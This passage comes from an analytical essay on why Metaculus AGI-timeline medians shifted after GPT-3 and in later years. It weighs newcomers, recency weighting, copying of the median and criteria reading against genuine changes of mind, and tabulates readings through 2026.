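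The same person very likely wrote *Updating my AI timelines* in December 2022, which moves the median to 2047. The main reason given is that language models were better at long chains of reasoning than the author had believed. Trying ChatGPT had shown the author that earlier prompts had failed to bring out what GPT-3 could do. A comparison of medians from the summer of 2020 would miss this reaction to GPT-3, which came two years later. By the time of the debate in *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Barnett was defending the short-timelines side. He expected US economic growth above 5% a year by about 2035 to 2040, though that is a much lower bar than radical progress.

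### Alex Irpan's before and after

*My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (Irpan, 2020), the post that prompted the LessWrong thread, compares Irpan's new dates for AGI with those he gave in 2015. It is a rare record of one person's forecasts before and after a change of mind. Irpan defined AGI as a system that matches or exceeds people at almost all economically valuable work.

| Chance that AGI has arrived | Forecast in 2015 | Forecast in 2020 |
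|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2045 | 2035 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2045 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2070 |

Irpan changed his forecast partly to correct for overconfidence. Progress had surprised him in both directions, so he widened the range. The 10% date had to move furthest because it had been only five years before the median. He had also underestimated how much improved tools speed up research. He had expected a shortage of hand-labeled data to stall progress, but changed his mind when methods that learn from raw text and images improved faster than he had expected.

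Irpan also raised his estimate of computation's share of progress from 50% in 2015 to 65% by 2020, with better algorithms accounting for the rest. Astral Codex Ten reports growth rates for the following years that put computation's share of the gain at about 54% on a logarithmic scale, closer to his 2015 estimate.

GPT-3 fits several of these reasons, and its results were better than Irpan had expected. But he had changed his dates before people started experimenting with GPT-3. It prompted him to explain the change publicly, and he didn't think it justified a radical revision by itself.

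## Whether forecasters changed their minds

Irpan recorded his old dates, his new dates and his reasons for the change. A community median comes without reasons, and it can move in several ways:

- People who have already forecast revise their dates.
- New people join who expect AGI earlier or later than the existing forecasters do.
- Users copy the current median, which adds forecasts but no information.
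- Users read the resolution criteria and begin to answer them literally, where before they had answered "when will AGI come?"

GPT-3 could have caused any of these. It may have convinced existing forecasters or drawn enthusiasts to the site.

### How newcomers can move a median by years

Suppose 100 people answer a date question in 2020, and each spreads probability evenly from 2020 to 2080, so the community median is 2050. Ten enthusiasts then join, and each spreads it evenly from 2020 to 2040. If every forecast counted equally, the median would move to 2047.

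Under Metaculus's current recency weighting, however, the ten newcomers hold about 42% of the weight. The combined probability that AGI arrives within *t* years, for *t* up to 20, is then

$$F(t) = 0.58 \times \frac{t}{60} + 0.42 \times \frac{t}{20}$$

This reaches 50% after about 16 years, so the median is now 2036. It has moved 14 years and nobody has changed their mind.

If nobody joins but ten of the original hundred adopt the enthusiasts' view, their new forecasts count as the most recent ones, and the median is again in 2036. The chart therefore doesn't show whether ten forecasters changed their minds or ten new ones joined.

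Individual forecast histories would show whether forecasters changed their minds. An analyst could recalculate the median using only people who forecast both before and after the GPT-3 paper. If that group's median fell as far as the full median, people changed their minds, but if it didn't change, newcomers caused the fall. The histories would also show how many users entered a forecast that matched the community's at the time, which would suggest copying. They wouldn't show who had read the criteria.

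Nobody appears to have published these histories for 2020. The series that Gabe M plotted in 2023 contains only the combined forecast.

### The drop of April 2022

The best documented comparison comes from almost two years later. When the January 2020 question had 298 forecasters, its median moved from 2043 to 2039 within a week. By Metaculus's √*n* rule of thumb, a large move needed 17 or 18 new forecasts, and a commenter noted that nearly that many had been added. By 12 April the median was 2036, six years earlier than before the drop. The number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354 in a month, and about 60 of the new forecasters joined within a few days.

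If none of the earlier forecasters had updated during that month, the 70 newcomers would have held about 87% of the weight, so they alone could have caused the whole drop. But some of the earlier forecasters probably did update, because there was plenty of news to react to. Another commenter raised both possibilities at the time and couldn't choose between them.

The median had reached 2033 by 18 April, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), which called the move the sharpest correction in the question's two-year history. The move coincided with three advances: the image generator DALL-E 2, Google's language model PaLM, and Chinchilla, a paper and model suggesting that developers had been training models inefficiently. But the post didn't rate these as more important than GPT-3 or the first DALL-E, and called it odd that they had halved the expected wait from 20 years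 to 10.

Another explanation was social. Early that month Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher with a large following on LessWrong, posted that he expected AI to kill everyone, probably fairly soon. The post contained little new information about timing, but it alarmed people, and many of Metaculus's AI forecasters read LessWrong. Astral Codex Ten raised concerns about an information cascade, in which people treat one another's confidence as evidence.

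The same mixture of real news and excited discussion surrounded GPT-3 in the summer of 2020. The January 2020 question had fewer forecasters at that point, so it took fewer new forecasts to move it. The fall to 2032 is therefore weak evidence that the people who had forecast 2050 changed their minds.

### Copying the median and skipping the criteria

People were already worried about copying in 2020. In a discussion shortly before Barnett's question opened, one user said their opinion of Metaculus had worsened as they watched people "piling in on the median". The same user was reassured, though, that accuracy didn't seem to fall as the time between a question's closing and its resolution grew.

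One respondent defended copying the community median, arguing that people with little time or knowledge will usually forecast better that way. But if too many people do it, they dilute the informed forecasts and make the median look better supported than it is. The respondent suggested that users should depart from the median on about two questions for every one where they follow it, and suspected that the real ratio was lower. They also proposed that Metaculus ask users to label each update, for instance as a new calculation or a move to the median, which would have answered much of the question about whether forecasters changed their minds in 2020.

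An experienced forecaster thought the best individuals beat the combined forecast when they enter a prediction, especially if they have spent a while on it. The combined forecast usually catches up because it takes in new information faster.

Copying alone is unlikely to have started the 2020 fall. If a new user enters exactly the community's curve, the combined curve doesn't change, because everyone else's forecasts keep their relative weights. But copying can make a move last. If ten enthusiasts pull the median to 2036 and twenty people copy the resulting curve, the median will stay near 2036 even if the enthusiasts later withdraw.

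In the same discussion, one participant noted that the January 2020 question's four tests differed a good deal from the usual idea of AGI, and that nobody knew how many forecasters had read them. Another replied that most Metaculus users were used to checking how a question's conditions differ from its title. That is plausible for regular users, but less so for people who arrive because a language model is in the news, and these newcomers matter most for a sudden change in the forecast.

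Reading the conditions could also have led users to forecast earlier dates. A user who thought human-level AI was 40 years away might expect an AI to pass the four tests in only 15. If GPT-3 prompted that user to return to the page and read it properly, the new forecast would look like a change of mind about AI.

### The question about surprise

Metaculus also had a question designed to detect an abrupt change in expectations. In *Will AI progress surprise us by predictions of AGI jumping sharply?*, Tamay asked whether the odds on the 2016 parity question would at least triple. The concern was that AI might advance in a few large jumps, which could give one developer a decisive lead.

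The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For the odds to triple, a forecast of 60% would have to rise to 81.8% (from odds of 1.5 to 4.5), and a forecast of 90% to 96.4%. According to the full conditions, which are copied in Manifold's market *Will AI progress surprise Metaculus?*, the odds must triple within some two-month period before the question closes, in both the community forecast and the separate Metaculus prediction. The Metaculus prediction gave more weight to users with good records, so a crowd of newcomers would have had more trouble meeting the conditions than moving the community forecast.

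The question was probably open when GPT-3 came out. Its page shows no opening date, but its number, 1394, is lower than that of question 1538, which opened on 5 November 2018 (Metaculus, 2018). It was still open in October 2024, when its 526 forecasters gave a tripling an 80% chance. So GPT-3 didn't trigger it, or at least nobody resolved it on that basis. How close GPT-3 came to triggering it is unknown, because no parity forecast survives from mid-2020.

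The question can miss a large change in expectations if the change is gradual. The median forecast for parity before 2040 was 97.5% in October 2024, according to a copy of Anthony's question, and 96% in November 2025. If it had been 60% in mid-2020, the odds would have grown 26-fold by October 2024, almost as much as three triplings, without a recorded tripling within any two-month period.

Metaculus' *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?*, an entry in an essay contest on the site, looked at narrower forecasts and found a mixed record. Before a 2019 contest in the video game StarCraft, the community expected an AI to beat a professional in 18 months, and it still expected a six-month wait when the AI won. AI also learned to write code sooner than forecasters had predicted. But progress in protein folding and poker was not clearly surprising, and AI took longer than forecasters had expected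 to beat *Montezuma's Revenge*, the video game in the January 2020 question. The essay sensibly noted that good forecasters should be surprised by slow progress about as often as by fast progress.

### Whether the 2020 shift lasted

The drop to 2032 on the January 2020 question didn't last. By October 2021, the median had climbed back to as late as 2047. Some increase is normal as time passes without AGI. A forecaster who always puts AGI 12 years away moves the date one year later each year, but that would account for about one of the 15 years.

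One commenter suggested that the median rose in 2021 because people had grown impatient that OpenAI hadn't announced GPT-4. Gwern, in the discussion of Leong's 2023 post, found the rise puzzling, since research that year had kept supporting the scaling hypothesis. The median on the August 2020 question also rose in 2021, so the cause was probably not specific to one question's criteria. People who joined later may have been less excited about GPT-3 than those who forecast in the summer of 2020. That would fit the rise, but it is a guess without individual forecasters' histories.

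The trend then reversed. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the medians on 31 October 2022 as 2028 for the January 2020 question and 2040 for the August 2020 question. In March 2023, Leong put the medians a little over two years and about ten years away, respectively. Gabe M drew a straight line through the August 2020 question's history, which readers could easily take as a forecast that AGI would arrive in October 2025.

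Critics had good reasons to doubt the trend line. When Gabe M used only the data from 2022 onward, the forecast date fell by 16 years per calendar year instead of 5.5, and reached the current date on October 31, 2023. The user dsj saw one steep drop in early 2022 followed by a nearly flat stretch, which would mean there was no steady trend to extend. The original line also matched later forecasts poorly. It gives 2045 for April 2022, the same as the median recorded that month, but about 2040 for March 2023, when the actual median was around 2033. The line reached the current date in the autumn of 2025, when the median was June 2033.

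The median also moved a long way within months. On the August 2020 question, it went from June 2036 at one point in July 2022 to July 2043 in September. Someone who saw only those two readings might think AI had suffered a serious setback that summer.

### Whether predictable revisions are mistakes

After the drop of April 2022, Yudkowsky complained that Metaculus had moved about five years on evidence that hadn't moved him at all. He implied that it would have to move again within three years, and later claimed credit when it did. The argument behind this is that people who can foresee a revision should make it now. For a fixed event, such as AGI arriving before 2040, a consistent forecaster's probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later:

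$$P_{\text{today}} = E[P_{\text{later}}]$$

The rule applies to probabilities, but a forecaster's median can break it even if the forecaster makes no mistake. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AGI arrives in 2030 and a 70% chance that it arrives in 2060, and will soon learn which is right. The median today is 2060. The later median will be either 2030 or 2060, and the average weighted by those probabilities is 2051, so the forecaster expects the median to move nine years earlier on average. Many of the LessWrong forecasts from 2020 had roughly this shape.

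A critic also pointed out that Yudkowsky's prediction was easy. The critic gave an 80% chance that the median on the general AI question would move at least five years earlier within three years, and an 85% chance that it would move at least five years later. Both happened. Large moves in both directions show that the median was volatile, not that it was biased toward late dates.

In March 2023, Metaculus users expected superintelligence 42.6 months after weakly general AI, yet the medians of the two AGI questions were about eight years apart. These forecasts don't fit together well, because a superintelligent system should be able to pass the tests in the August 2020 question. The gap between two medians needn't equal the median gap, but this difference is large. The critic attributed the inconsistency to Metaculus's dependence on unpaid volunteers, who didn't have time to reconcile thousands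 of questions. At the time, only 601 users had more than 1,000 points, a total that takes little forecasting to reach.

People similarly disagreed about whether forecasters had been too slow. Some argued that anyone who understood GPT-3 should have expected its successors and moved their dates "all the way" in 2020. Someone replying to Leong objected that, before the public could use these models, outsiders had no good way to tell them from overhyped products such as IBM's Watson. On this view, a late revision can be reasonable because most people didn't have the evidence earlier.

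Metaculus's track record on AI gives some support to the claim that its forecasters were wrong. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds AI safety work, found that Metaculus did only slightly better than chance on a set of AI forecasts, though most of them came due before or very soon after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

### Readings from 2025 and 2026

The median for the August 2020 question was April 2030 in February 2025, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly* (2020). It then rose to 2033 and was still there in February 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*. A June copy of a question list that includes Anthony's also shows 2033. The series for the January 2020 question begins with an August 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and* (2020). The table gives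 interquartile ranges in brackets where available.

| Date of reading | January 2020 question | August 2020 question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | No reading | 4 April 2030 (Oct 2026–Apr 2038) | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 (Jan 2026–Jun 2030) | No reading | Metaculus |
| Autumn 2025 | 10 November 2027 | June 2033 (Oct 2028–Jun 2045) | Metaculus |
| 26 February 2026 | No reading | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
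| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 (Nov 2026–Mar 2032) | February 2033 (Mar 2029–Jun 2041) | Anthony |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 (Sep 2026–Nov 2029) | 8 November 2030 (Mar 2028–Oct 2036) | Metaculus |
| 6 December 2026 | No reading | 15 April 2030 | Metaculus |

The median date for the August 2020 question moved three years later and then three years earlier, ending within two weeks of where it began. Newcomers may have caused the move to later dates, since the number of forecasters grew from 1,499 to about 1,800 between February and the autumn of 2025. The move back after June 2026 is more likely to reflect forecasters changing their minds, because their number stayed at about 1,900. But almost 100 newcomers could have joined without changing that rough count, and their forecasts might have carried up to two-thirds of the weight in the median.

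The rise looks like a mistake in hindsight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, and only the leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic. So the median moved later while AI was advancing faster than most people had predicted. Forecasters could still have had good reasons to expect delays on one of the specific tests, such as assembling the model car.

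Neither question had resolved at its latest reading. In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the January 2020 question's four tests as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. But the question requires a single system to pass all four tests. GPT-3 is also a doubtful choice for the Winograd test, because Gwern had expected that mastering Winogrande would take a far larger model.

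When Metaculus published the essay on milestones in 2022, AI was still far from meeting the question's requirement for Montezuma's Revenge. The question allowed 100 hours of play, which is about 22 million frames at 60 frames per second. The best system had needed 1.2 billion frames to explore nearly all the rooms.

Some forecasters may think that a system able to pass already exists. The lower quartile in the copy from 26 October 2026 is 23 September 2026, so the combined forecast put more than a quarter of its probability on dates before the copy was made. Some of that probability probably comes from forecasts that nobody has updated. But the question resolves to the date when a system was first publicly described, so one of those dates could still prove correct if an existing model is later shown to pass.
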